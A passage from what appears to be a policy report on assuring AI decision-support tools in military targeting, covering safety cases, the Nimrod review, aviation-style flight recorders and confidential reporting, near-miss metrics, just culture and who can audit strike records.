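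| 2. Every site reaches the strike list through the software that displays the dates | Auditors match the firing units' own records of orders with entries on the list | Staff added targets from an ally's spreadsheet |
| 3. The dates appear on the approving officer's screen before approval | Replays of the screens, with the times from the system log | The phone version of the page leaves the dates out |
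| 4. Software updates do not remove or change the dates | The command repeats the display test before releasing each update | The supplier changed the page overnight and nobody repeated the test |

If all four sub-claims hold, somebody sees the age of the data for every site on the list, including any now in civilian use. But the argument fails if any one of them does. If each sub-claim failed for a different 1 per cent of entries, the main claim would fail for 4 per cent, or 40 entries on a list of 1,000.

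Sampling also cannot establish that no entry has a false date. Even if a sample of 300 entries from a database of 20,000 contains no false dates, the rule of three implies that about 200 entries in the database could still have one.

The command could address part of the problem with what Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call a guard, a relatively simple program that checks a more complicated system as it runs. A guard could block any entry that lacked one of the three dates. Each date is either present or missing, which gives eight combinations, and only the one with all three dates should pass. Testers can try all eight, which is far easier than testing an image-recognition model.

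The guard could not check whether a date was true, so the command would still need the audit for the first sub-claim. The command should also either state how many false dates it will tolerate or limit its main claim to the recorded age of the data.

### The wrong claim and the wrong boundary

A command could prove every line of this case and still bomb a school, because the main claim requires only that someone sees the age of the data, not that anyone acts on it. In Iran, commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. If the warning for Minab included the age of the data, the main claim was true when the missiles hit the school there.

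A better case would add the claim that nobody approves an entry older than a set limit until an analyst has rechecked the site or a named commander has accepted the risk in writing. The evidence would be the record of each recheck or acceptance. Assessors would need to check whether commanders were signing hundreds of acceptances at once, which would cast doubt on the claim.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical systems for decades, argue that choosing the requirements is where modern aviation goes wrong. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps:

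1. Describe the surroundings in which the system will work.
2. State what the system should do there.
3. Find the ways in which it could cause harm.
4. Set safety requirements to prevent that harm.
5. Check that these requirements deal with all the hazards.
6. Specify how the system will work.
7. Build it and verify that it meets the requirements.
8. Put the whole argument together in an assurance case.

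By their account, no accident involving a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the seventh step. They trace the failures to the first five steps. They give the example of the 737 MAX crashes, where Boeing had not dealt with what would happen if a single sensor failed. In the case about target dates, testing the display is part of the seventh step, and noticing that officers can ignore the dates is part of the fifth.

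They see three main ways AI assurance can go wrong. Assessors can address the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the right ones, or fail to explain their claims to the public. In targeting, a headquarters might measure how well a model recognises vehicles when the greater danger is an outdated database. It might rely on a few days of testers trying to trick the model. Or it might announce that humans make every decision without explaining how much time they have for each one.

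Bloomfield and Rushby also warn against drawing a system's boundary too narrowly, around an algorithm instead of the people and organisations that use it. At Minab, a boundary around the AI models would have left out the database with the false label and the separate tool that held the analyst's note.

The maker of a large language model cannot complete the first five steps, because it does not know whether a customer will use the model to summarise reports or rank targets. The company or command that builds the application has to complete them. The maker's safety tests can be useful evidence about one component, but they do not amount to a safety case for targeting.

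The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument, which Ibrahim Habli and colleagues at the University of York published in 2025, also starts from the whole system. Balanced means weighing safety alongside other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. Integrated means connecting technical evidence with the social setting, and grounded means building on established safety practice, including the rule that greater risks need more evidence. For the strike list, the argument would also consider people living near the target, who are left out of a test of whether three dates appear on a screen.

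### The US framework

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) propose a similar method for the Pentagon, where several of them worked in the central AI office. They observe that separate teams usually review performance, safety, cybersecurity and ethics, and that each can approve a system without noticing a danger that involves more than one of these areas. For example, security testers might look only for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither would discover that an altered image could make the robot move dangerously.

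The proposed remedy is a single argument whose main claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk. The work has three phases.

In the first stage, "prepare for assurance", developers describe the need, the system, its users and the ways people might misuse it. They define the claims, decide what evidence each one needs and agree on how people will review and accept the case. For the strike list, the command would set the age limit for target data at this stage and choose who could accept an exception.

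The second phase, "establish assurance", is a cycle of testing and repair. The command might test the software with entries that have old dates, find that the phone page hides the dates, fix the page and test it again. The phase ends when the people named in the plan accept the case.

In the third phase, "maintain assurance", the command monitors the system, collects complaints and failures, and controls changes to the software. It reassesses the system at regular intervals, after major changes, and when it finds an unanticipated risk.

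The framework fills a gap in the Pentagon's general safety standard, which counts only unintentional harm as a mishap. Kapusta and colleagues use a broader definition that includes any undesirable impact on individuals, society or the mission. A deliberate strike on a truck that staff had mistaken for a launcher would clearly count as a mishap under that definition.

The framework from Kapusta and colleagues does not set an acceptable level of risk, choose test methods or assign roles, and they acknowledge that practical use would require more detail. It also defines a system as "assured" when the relevant people have enough confidence in it and have accepted the case, so a system could meet the definition even if all of those people were wrong.

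### JSP 936

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the British Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, applies to everyone in the ministry who develops or uses AI. It explicitly covers decision support, including tools that develop courses of action, allocate tasks or plan logistics. It does not cover ordinary search engines, predictive text or low-risk office tools.

The directive separates what people "must" do from what they "should" do. Project teams must identify everyone the system could affect, including civilians and the targets of military action. They must also analyse the hazards that AI introduces, define the conditions in which the system will work and set performance targets for those conditions. More serious ethical risks need more senior approval, and the most serious go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or to ministers. If a system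 in use behaves outside acceptable limits, staff must stop using it until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

One provision especially relevant to targeting recommends that, when AI advises an operator, the team identify other sources of the same information and where those sources came from. This helps show how much influence the AI has. If the AI labels an object in an image "rocket launcher" and the only other source is a report based on the same image, the operator has no independent check. Because the provision is a recommendation, a project could leave this step out.

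Recording provenance from collection onwards is compulsory, but this rule appears in a passage about data used to train and test models. It is less clear that the requirement covers the age of entries staff look up in a target database.

The directive also requires reliability "commensurate with the risk associated with failure", without setting numerical limits like those in aviation. This requirement can apply to very different uses, but two teams could reasonably set very different limits for the same targeting tool.

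The cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The Ministry of Defence reports in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) that each of its component organisations has since nominated a senior officer responsible for AI. The law firm Burges Salmon describes a Defence AI Centre handbook that treats assurance as a continuing cycle and recommends collecting each system's risks in a "system card".

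Outsiders cannot easily judge how well this works. The second part of JSP 936, which contains the detailed guidance, was not available to the public in 2025, according to the AI Knowledge Tree, a discussion tool developed with the ministry's research laboratory. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that the ministry had not yet turned the directive's requirements for monitoring and for continued assurance after a model changes into contract terms. A supplier might therefore have no contractual duty to provide the evidence a command needs.

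Burges Salmon's *Implementing dependable AI in defence* summarises one requirement of JSP 936 as adding AI-specific risks to a system's wider safety case. So British policy already applies to decision support, but that does not show that any particular system complies. The US framework, the BIG argument and Bloomfield and Rushby's approach are proposals, and none of the three papers reports using its method on a military decision support system.

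### Nimrod and the paper safety case

The main criticism of safety cases is that organisations can produce them without making anything safer. On 2 September 2006 a mid-air fire destroyed a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a safety case, completed by 2005.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led an independent review of the loss, published in 2009. According to the Military Aviation Authority's manual, he concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed from a valve, run back along the aircraft and met a hot-air pipe. The valve and pipe were probably both working as designed, but their placement was dangerous, and a safety case should have revealed that.

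The Nimrod case listed a fire detection and suppression system in that part of the aircraft, but there was none. It described the pipe as in use only when the engines started, although crews used it throughout their flights. It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 maintenance crews were finding about one leak a fortnight.

Someone could easily have noticed that last error, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year, each aircraft had 400 couplings, and the figure applied to each coupling separately. The crews would then have expected four leaks a year, but they were finding about 26.

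Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. The contractor's reports left 40 per cent of the hazards open. The full case could be read on only one computer terminal, at the contractor's site, and crews at the Nimrod's home base did not know it existed.

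More broadly, he argued that safety cases were too long, that consultants wrote them with little help from the people who used the equipment, and that they tended to support the conclusion the customer wanted. Auditors often checked the process instead of asking whether the argument was right.

Safety cases for decision support could easily repeat these mistakes. The assumption that "a human always decides" could discourage questions, as 30 years of flying did for the Nimrod. A case might rely on a second analyst watching the raw video when nobody has time to do so, and that safeguard would be as imaginary as the Nimrod's fire suppression. The Military Aviation Authority reports that Britain's workplace safety regulator has found poor cases to be weak on software, human factors and data of uncertain origin, which are the main components of decision support. A language model can now produce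 hundreds of plausible pages in minutes, so length is even weaker evidence of careful thought than it was in 2005.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod case failed because nobody tried hard enough to prove it wrong. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher whose work Haddon-Cave recommended, argued that engineers should start a case early enough for it to change the design, that operators should keep using it, and that skilled critics should challenge it. Bloomfield and Rushby want an argument to be "indefeasible", meaning that no known doubt remains that could overturn it. In practice, the case's owner must list the doubts, as in the last column of the strike-list table, and keep looking for evidence that one of them is true.

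This reply is convincing only if somebody acts on what the critics find. The Military Aviation Authority accepts that having a safety case does not reduce risk. The safety case's owner may also have good reasons not to look hard for flaws, so the critics need some independence from the owner.

### Decision records as counter-evidence

The Nimrod's maintenance records contained the evidence that its safety case was wrong, but nobody used them to correct it. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025) asks owners to have a way to monitor performance for such "counter-evidence" of safety, in addition to trials and analysis, when AI makes it impossible to comply fully with the normal rules. The notice mainly concerns AI that affects how an aircraft flies, but it also covers software that helps military air traffic controllers spot possible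 collisions. It suggests that its principles may also help people working on other uses.

For decision support, much of the counter-evidence would come from decision records. If the record of one approval shows that the officer's page left out the dates, the third sub-claim about the strike list is false. A software version that nobody tested counts against the fourth. A patrol report that a supposed barracks is now a clinic may reveal a false date or label, which would count against the first. Auditors need the firing units' records to test the second, because a target that bypassed the software would leave no decision record in it.

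Objections are useful even when nobody can yet tell who was right. If three analysts in a month write that a building's label looks wrong despite its recent review dates, the owner of the safety case should ask whether reviewers are renewing the dates without looking at the buildings. The owner can add that doubt to the safety case before anyone strikes a wrongly labelled building.

Other claims concern rates, so one bad record does not refute them. Suppose a case depends on analysts catching 90 per cent of out-of-date entries, and the command plants 50 such entries each month to check. It could decide in advance to review the case whenever analysts caught fewer than 40. If the true rate were still 90 per cent, the rule would trigger a needless review in about one month in 100. If the rate fell to 70 per cent, it would trigger a review in about nine months out of ten. Without a limit set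 in advance, the command could explain away each poor result.

### When to review the case again

A yearly review would be too slow for software that changes every few weeks, but repeating the whole safety case after every update could prevent any version from being approved. A clear argument shows which evidence each change affects. A new image-recognition model would not alter the dates on the approval page, so the display test would still be valid, but the command would have to repeat its tests of label accuracy and of how many errors analysts caught. If a language model wrote the summary that the colonel read, a new version might leave out the dates, so the command would have to repeat the display test too.

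A change to the settings or standard prompts should also count as a new version. The contract should require the supplier to announce every change and keep the previous version available until the command has finished testing the new one.

Moving a system to a new theatre of operations can invalidate evidence even if the software stays the same. The launcher detector described earlier, for example, gave mostly false flags in a district with few launchers. The target database may also be older or less complete for a country that intelligence agencies have seldom watched. JSP 936 requires teams to re-examine human control and accountability when the context of use changes, and RA 1205 calls for a review when an aircraft's operating context changes.

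A change in tempo is easier to overlook because nobody has to install anything or move anywhere. Ten analysts who each work ten hours a day have an hour for each target if there are 100 targets a day, but only six minutes if there are 1,000. A test at the slower pace gives little idea of how many errors they would catch at the faster one. RA 1205 does not list tempo as a reason for review, although it lists a major change in how a force intends to use an aircraft. A safety case for decision support should state the shortest time per target at which the command has tested its staff, and exclude anything faster.

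A command should begin that review before a war starts. If it expects to handle 1,000 targets a day, it should test its staff at that pace in peacetime. If the actual pace is higher, it can bring in more analysts or shorten the list. The Military Aviation Authority's manual also allows an owner to accept more risk for a military benefit, provided the owner understands the argument well enough to know what the extra risk is. For a strike list, the owner should record that decision with a name, a time and a reason before any extra target goes to a firing unit.

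## Flight recorders, incident reports and investigations without blame

The owner of a safety case can correct it only if they hear about failures in operations. In civil aviation, this information comes from recorders that run on every flight, crews who report their own mistakes, and accident investigators who play no part in punishing anyone. Engineers have proposed similar arrangements for AI, but most of the proposals concern robots and other machines that act by themselves.

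### What a flight recorder captures

A flight data recorder stores measurements of an aircraft's movements, controls and equipment in a unit built to survive a crash. eCFR's *§ 121.344 Digital flight data recorders for transport category airplanes*, the US rule for airliners, lists 91 measurements, and airliners built since August 2002 generally must record at least 88 of them. The recorder runs from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll.

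Some of the measurements let investigators distinguish what the crew did from what the aircraft did. The recorder stores the pilot's movement of the controls and the position of the wing and tail surfaces they move, so if the nose drops, investigators can tell whether the pilot pushed it down. It also stores the autopilot's mode, warnings and the format of the cockpit displays. Investigators of the Patriot launch that destroyed an F/A-18 in 2003 needed the same kind of record.

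These measurements do not show what the pilots noticed or understood. A separate cockpit voice recorder helps with that, as it did after a US Army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River near Washington on 29 January 2025, killing all 67 people aboard. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) presented Congress with the analysis by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents. A controller had told the helicopter crew that the airliner was circling to another runway, but the helicopter's voice recorder captured the message without the word "circling". Shortly before the collision, the controller told the crew to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked the words "pass behind that".

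A recording made only in the control tower would have suggested that the crew had received both messages in full. Similarly, what a targeting system sends can differ from what appears on the colonel's screen.

Airlines have to keep only the latest 25 hours of flight data, but after a serious accident they must keep the data for at least 60 days. That is usually enough, because people know at once when an airliner has crashed. A military staff that strikes the wrong truck may not find out for days. If its software ran round the clock and kept only 25 hours of data, it would overwrite the record of a colonel's approval of the strike long before a patrol reported that the truck was civilian.

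### Monitoring routine flights

Flight data monitoring is the regular analysis of recordings from ordinary flights. The airline downloads the data, and software flags anything outside set limits, such as an approach flown too fast. Analysts then look for patterns across many flights. Suppose 60 of an airline's 2,000 approaches to one airport were too fast, a rate of 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent at most airports. The airline could change the procedure there before an aircraft ran off the runway. Under US rules, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not use data from an approved monitoring programme to penalise the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

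The Potomac collision shows what can happen when nobody analyses the data. Using flight records that the FAA already had, the NTSB counted 4,067 encounters between January 2018 and February 2025 in which an aeroplane and a helicopter on one of two local routes came within 1,000 feet of each other. In 348 of them, the distance was 500 feet or less. Even a helicopter flying along the eastern shore at the route's maximum altitude had only about 75 feet of vertical separation from an airliner approaching the runway involved in the collision.

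The Army had no flight data monitoring programme for helicopters near major airports, according to the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026). Its safety staff therefore did not notice that crews routinely flew above the permitted altitude. The NTSB listed the Army's incomplete safety management system among the contributing factors in the collision.

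A command could monitor its decision records in the same way. Software could flag each approval in which nobody opened the video, the officer spent less than 15 seconds on the page, or the image was older than the command's limit. If 100 of 2,000 approvals lacked a video check one month and 400 did the next, the command could look for the reason without waiting for a wrongful strike. It might find that a software update had moved the video to a second page.

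Choosing the limits is harder than in aviation, where engineers know the speed below which a wing stops producing enough lift. Nobody knows how many seconds are too few for approving a target. Twelve seconds might be enough for an officer who had studied the same site the day before. The command could set provisional limits by running exercises with planted errors and measuring how long officers took when they missed one. Officers who learned the limit could also leave the page open to avoid a flag, so a flag is a reason to review a decision but only weak evidence of a fault.

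### Confidential reports

Some hazards do not show up in flight recorder data. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles Airport in Virginia, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to warn TWA's.

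The analyst who noticed changes at the Minab school in 2019 faced a similar obstacle, because the tool that held the warning was not linked to the database planners used.

The FAA responded to the TWA crash by paying NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). It opened in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others can report any event they think was unsafe. An analyst studies each report, removes details that could identify people and, if the danger seems urgent, alerts an organisation that can fix it. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports.

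People who send reports get confidentiality and limited protection from punishment. The FAA may not ask who sent a report, and NASA may not tell the FAA. NASA (2021) summarises the rule on punishment as a ban on using a report, or information derived from it, for discipline. The FAA's *Advisory Circular 00-46D* explains that the FAA can still pursue a violation it learns of in some other way. But it will waive the penalty if the person sent a report within ten days, committed the violation inadvertently, had no other violation in the previous five years, and did nothing that cast doubt on their fitness to hold a licence.

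Neither protection covers accidents or crimes. NASA passes reports of those to the responsible agencies with the names attached.

A similar system for targeting might receive a report like this hypothetical one: "I nearly validated a truck as a launcher because the phone version of the page does not show the age of the image." The command could then check every phone, which would be more useful than knowing who wrote the report.

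Confidentiality would protect a targeting officer less than it protects a pilot. NASA can hide one pilot among many thousands, but a targeting cell of 20 people may have only one major on each shift. An auditor could also find much of what the officer confessed in the decision record. The waiver of penalties therefore matters more than anonymity. The ten-day limit should run from the day someone discovers the error, since the staff may not learn what was in a truck until weeks later.

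Pilots and analysts also have different motives for reporting problems. A pilot who conceals a hazard may later die from it, but an analyst is seldom in danger when software mislabels a truck. Many analysts would still report the error to avoid killing a civilian, though a command should not assume that they will be as forthcoming as pilots.

### Why counts of reports are not rates

In its first years, the ASRS received about 400 reports a month. By 2023 the average was 8,841, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Reports increased 22-fold because more people knew about the system, trusted it and found it easy to use, and because there was more traffic to report on, not because flying became that much more dangerous.

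Comparisons between groups can mislead in the same way. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 reports in February 2026 and controllers sent 266, but pilots did not necessarily make 18 times as many mistakes. The FAA warns that willingness to report varies widely between groups and that NASA does not verify most reports. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. The FAA therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends, but considers them very effective for identifying hazards.

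Suppose one targeting cell reports 40 near misses in a month and another reports five. The first may have had 50 near misses and reported 80 per cent of them, while the second had 100 and reported 5 per cent. A commander who praised the second cell for its low count would teach both to report less.

Estimating a rate requires a known number of decisions and a sample in which each had a known chance of selection. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) makes this point about a separate NASA project, a survey of pilots meant to provide the rates that voluntary reports could not. The survey had such serious flaws that the report advised against using its published data to calculate rates. For targeting, the random sample of decisions described for after-action reviews can give a rate, and voluntary reports can suggest what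 reviewers should look for in that sample.

### Just culture and separate inquiries

In a just culture, people can report honest errors without being punished, but reckless or deliberate misconduct can still be punished. An amnesty would also protect an officer who knowingly ignored a warning. A colonel who skipped the video because the new page hid it made an honest error. A colonel who knew that orders required watching it, but approved 50 targets without doing so to finish a shift early, was probably reckless. An analyst who recorded a video check that never took place acted deliberately.

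Monitoring data can help distinguish one officer's lapse from common practice. If officers skipped the video in 60 of the last 100 approvals, the colonel was following the habits of the headquarters, and punishing only the colonel would leave those habits in place.

Aviation also separates learning from punishment in its accident inquiries. Under Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which the UN aviation agency ICAO maintains, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents. Investigations do not assign blame or liability, which courts and regulators can consider in separate proceedings. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) reports that organisations in safety-critical industries often do the same internally by keeping safety teams separate, and that managers do not normally use these teams' information for discipline.

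The protection has limits. Under Annex 13, a country's designated authority can release witness statements or cockpit voice recordings if it decides the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. After a turboprop crashed in New Zealand in 1995, killing four people, police went to court to get the cockpit voice recording. The captain was charged with manslaughter and acquitted by a jury in 2001.

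### Two investigations for military aircraft

Armed forces often investigate a serious aircraft accident twice. In the US Air Force, a safety board looks for causes so that commanders can quickly prevent a repeat. An accident board then prepares a public account and gathers evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary cases.

| | Safety board | Accident board |
|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | May receive a promise of confidentiality | Receive no such promise |
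| Recorder data, wreckage and maintenance records | Collects them and passes them on | Can use them |
| Conclusions about causes | Privileged | Usually public |

The Air Force withholds privileged material from the public and does not use it for discipline or in court. The accident board cannot read the confidential statements, so it has to interview the witnesses again. A pilot sued several companies over injuries suffered while ejecting from an aircraft, and the companies asked the Air Force for the confidential statements in its safety report. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to refuse.

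The public can still learn a good deal under this arrangement. After an Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people, the accident board published its findings in 2024. It blamed a gearbox failure and the pilot's decision to keep flying after several warnings.

A command could divide the evidence about the grocer's truck in the same way. Both investigations would receive the images, system logs and model versions, but only the safety investigators would hear confidential accounts of why people trusted the label. As with the Pentagon's general safety standard, the rules would have to explicitly cover a deliberate strike on a misidentified truck.

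### Proposals to carry these methods to AI

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. They call it "ethical" because they think it would be wrong to use such machines without one. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that deal directly with people, such as care-home assistants. The box records camera images, sounds, motor commands, and the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. Data flow only from the robot to the box, so recording cannot alter the robot's behaviour.

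A targeting staff would need a stricter standard. The draft requires the robot's operating records to include the time and a checksum, a short code that reveals accidental damage to the data but would not stop deliberate tampering. Almost everything else is optional, so a compliant recorder could omit all of the robot's decisions and the reasons for them. New data also overwrite the oldest, as in an aircraft's flight recorder.

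The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) extends the idea of a black box to AI systems in general, with a recorder that would capture the operator's behaviour as well as the machine's. That makes it a better fit for decision support, although designers would still have to choose what to record.

A recorder is useful only if investigators have a method for analysing its data. Winfield, Winkle and colleagues recommend "why-because analysis", in which investigators list the events and test each proposed cause by asking whether the outcome would have happened without it. They try it on an invented case in which Rose, an elderly woman, falls while reaching for a high cupboard and her care robot fails to call for help. The recorder shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the sensors in her home. The robot had announced the fault aloud to Rose, who probably did not understand it,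 when it should have alerted an engineer.

The investigators draw one chain of causes for Rose's fall and another for the missing alarm, and conclude that the robot contributed only to the missing alarm. The truck strike also has two chains, one for why the system called a grocer's truck a launcher and one for why nobody stopped the strike. The second would include an objection that nobody answered. Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, later staged an accident with a wearable robot. Volunteer investigators interviewed the witnesses and compared their accounts with the black box data. A command could stage a mistaken strike in an exercise to find out whether outsiders could explain it from the command's records.

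Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*, propose that independent auditors check an assessment of risks before use, a trail of records during use, and compliance with local rules. They also want anonymised data on accidents and near misses in a public repository. This would go further than US aviation, where the public sees only some analysis of the combined data. The proposal covers systems that make decisions and act on them automatically, so it leaves out military decision support. The closest it comes to decision support is a remark that financial trading firms, which log every trade, may need to record more about how machines aided the decision.

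The best-known database of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, opened in 2020 and relies largely on press reports. It can include a wrongful strike that journalists have uncovered, but it is unlikely to include a wrong target that military staff rejected before a strike. Outsiders also usually cannot confirm from press reports what the software contributed.

Two other recent works do cover military decision support. *Technology and tactics* (Assaad and Williams, 2026) applies safety engineering to software that advises leaders on whether to go to war, and defines safety about as broadly as Kapusta and colleagues do. *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (Brown, Joe and colleagues, 2026) describes a US House subcommittee's proposal for a Pentagon reporting programme that would cover AI across the department and protect people who report in good faith.

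### Near misses in decision support

Aviation investigators can measure a near miss in feet, but a wrong target that staff nominate and then drop is harder to classify, because later checks are meant to catch such errors. The House proposal would count as an incident any event in which AI "could foreseeably cause unintended harm". If that covered every wrong label that an analyst rejected, a system might produce 100 incidents a day from 1,000 nominations.

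Reporting criteria that are too broad could bring a safety office 100 trivial reports a day and cause it to miss a serious one. Air traffic controllers face a similar problem with automatic warnings about possible collisions. Homendy cites an analysis of 607 warnings, from which researchers estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of such warnings are a nuisance. Controllers who see many needless warnings may respond poorly to a critical one.

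A near miss in decision support can be defined as an event in which the system gave a wrong output, showed out-of-date data or failed to flag something it should have, and the error got past at least one person or check meant to stop it, but a later check or luck prevented harm.

| Event | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst sees crates on the truck and rejects the launcher label | Routine correction | The first check worked |
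| The analyst and the major accept the label, but the colonel sees the crates and drops the target | Near miss | Two checks failed |
| The colonel approves the strike, but cloud hides the truck and the drone turns back | Near miss of the most serious kind | Every check failed |
| The software leaves a real launcher unmarked, and a patrol finds it before it fires | Near miss | The analyst did not notice it either |
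| The drone destroys the grocer's truck | Accident, possibly a crime | The error did harm |

The number of checks an error passed takes the place of the distance between two aircraft. The invented figures below show why this number is useful. The system nominates 100 wrong targets each month, and the analysts become less careful in the second month.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
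| Analysts reject | 80 | 60 |
| Majors reject | 15 | 30 |
| Colonels reject | 4 | 8 |
| Wrongful strikes | 1 | 2 |
| Near misses (rejected by majors or colonels) | 19 | 38 |

A rise from one wrongful strike to two could easily be chance, but a rise in near misses from 19 to 38 would happen by chance only about once in 100 such comparisons. That would give the command good reason to look at the analysts' work before more people died.

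These figures hold only if someone finds out which nominations were wrong, so the command would again need to check a random sample of dropped targets, including any that staff dropped just because a more urgent one appeared.

A low count of near misses can also be a bad sign. If the analyst, the major and the colonel all rely on the same false database entry, none of them will reject the target, and no near miss will be recorded before the strike. The school in Minab reportedly passed several reviews as a target in this way.

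### When the mistake may be a crime

Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an honest mistake about a target generally is not. Lawyers disagree about whether some reckless attacks are war crimes. Countries have a duty to investigate credible allegations of war crimes, so a command cannot promise that nobody will ask who was responsible for the grocer's death.

Suppose a colonel tells a safety investigator, "I saw the warning about the old image and approved the strike anyway, because we were behind schedule." The log shows that the warning was on the screen for 12 seconds, but not whether the colonel read it. If the statement is confidential, prosecutors may be unable to prove recklessness, but without confidentiality the colonel would probably say nothing, and the command might never learn that its schedule leads officers to ignore warnings.

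Good decision records reduce this conflict because prosecutors can use the logs and images whatever the witnesses say. Some conflict remains because a case about recklessness depends on what the colonel knew and thought, and the records show that least well.

The ASRS excludes accidents and crimes from its protections, which suggests a partial answer. Staff could report near misses confidentially and have penalties waived for honest errors, which would do little harm to justice because nobody was hurt. After a strike that may have killed civilians, there would always be a legal investigation, and a safety investigation could run alongside it. The legal investigators would first decide whom they suspected. Safety investigators would make no promises to those people but could offer confidentiality to others, such as the technician who knew that the warning often failed to appear.

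The safety investigators could also circulate urgent findings without waiting for a verdict. After the Minab strike, for example, such investigators could have warned other commanders, without naming anyone, that target labels might be older than their review dates.

Under this arrangement, a witness who received a promise may later become a suspect, and a command that broke the promise would struggle to get candid statements again. A command could also call a suspicious strike a safety matter to keep it secret, so the safety investigation must never replace the legal one.

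Investigators cannot always separate near misses from past deaths. An analyst might report that the phone page has hidden the age of images for two months, during which officers may have approved dozens of strikes from it. The command would have to re-examine those strikes, and could do so from the logs without revealing who sent the report.

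## Who audits, what they may see and what the law requires

Hardly anyone can audit military targeting, because an auditor must be independent of the command, hold a security clearance and have the power to obtain records that the command or its supplier would rather keep. A command that re-examines its strikes from its own logs is checking its own work, so its review is not an independent audit.

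### Independence, clearance and power to compel records

The table compares possible auditors of a US command.

| Auditor | Independence | Access to secret records | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit | None | Full, for its own operations | The commander can order staff to produce records |
| Director of Operational Test and Evaluation | Separate from the programmes under test, but answers to the defence secretary | Any department record the director considers necessary | Strong inside the department, weak over suppliers |
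| Inspector general | Separate from the commands, but the president can dismiss the office-holder | Broad, though the secretary can stop some audits | Can subpoena suppliers |
| Congress and its audit office | A separate branch of government | Some members and staff have access, but often depend on what officials disclose | Subpoenas and control of the budget |
| Outside evaluators | High, unless the department pays them | Only what the department grants | None |
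| International bodies | High | Rarely any | Usually depends on the country's consent |

The unit should not choose which records an auditor sees, even though it knows the most and can act the fastest. Suppose a unit holds 3,000 approval records, 60 of them seriously flawed, and gives an auditor 300 that include none of the flawed ones. A random sample of 300 would miss all 60 less than once in 500 tries. An auditor who can read every record the unit offers may still learn very little if the unit picks the sample.

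Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after complaints that the armed services were too lenient in testing their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office, which then oversaw more than 200 programmes, to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, arguing that it duplicated other offices' work. The cut matters especially for AI, because software that changes every few weeks needs repeated testing.

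The Pentagon's inspector general has the widest formal reach. The office can examine the department's records and subpoena documents from companies, so it could compare a command's log with a supplier's. But the defence secretary can, on national security grounds, stop an audit that involves operational plans or intelligence, and must then give Congress the reasons. President Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen inspectors general in other departments.

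The inspector general reported in May 2026 on civilian harm mitigation, the Pentagon's work to prevent harm to civilians and respond when it occurs. According to Just Security, the written policies remain intact, but the resources for carrying them out have fallen drastically since early 2025. An auditor of this work therefore needs to look beyond the policies, because someone who read only those would conclude that the system was working.

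Congress can question officials under oath and withhold money until it gets an answer. Its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, had criticised the military's target database six years before the Minab strike, which shows that correct audit findings do not always lead to change.

Outside evaluators include universities, companies and monitoring groups such as Airwars. They can publish their findings but cannot demand logs. Court cases also sometimes make information public. For example, the Pentagon's AI chief made the claim about 2,000 targets in 96 hours in a sworn declaration for a lawsuit against xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. Such a statement is useful evidence, but the official who writes it decides how much to include.

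International bodies have the least access. The International Criminal Court can investigate crimes on a member state's territory, but neither the United States nor Iran is a member. The International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a panel of 15 experts, can investigate only with the consent of the countries concerned. It has existed since 1991 but did not carry out its first investigation until 2017.

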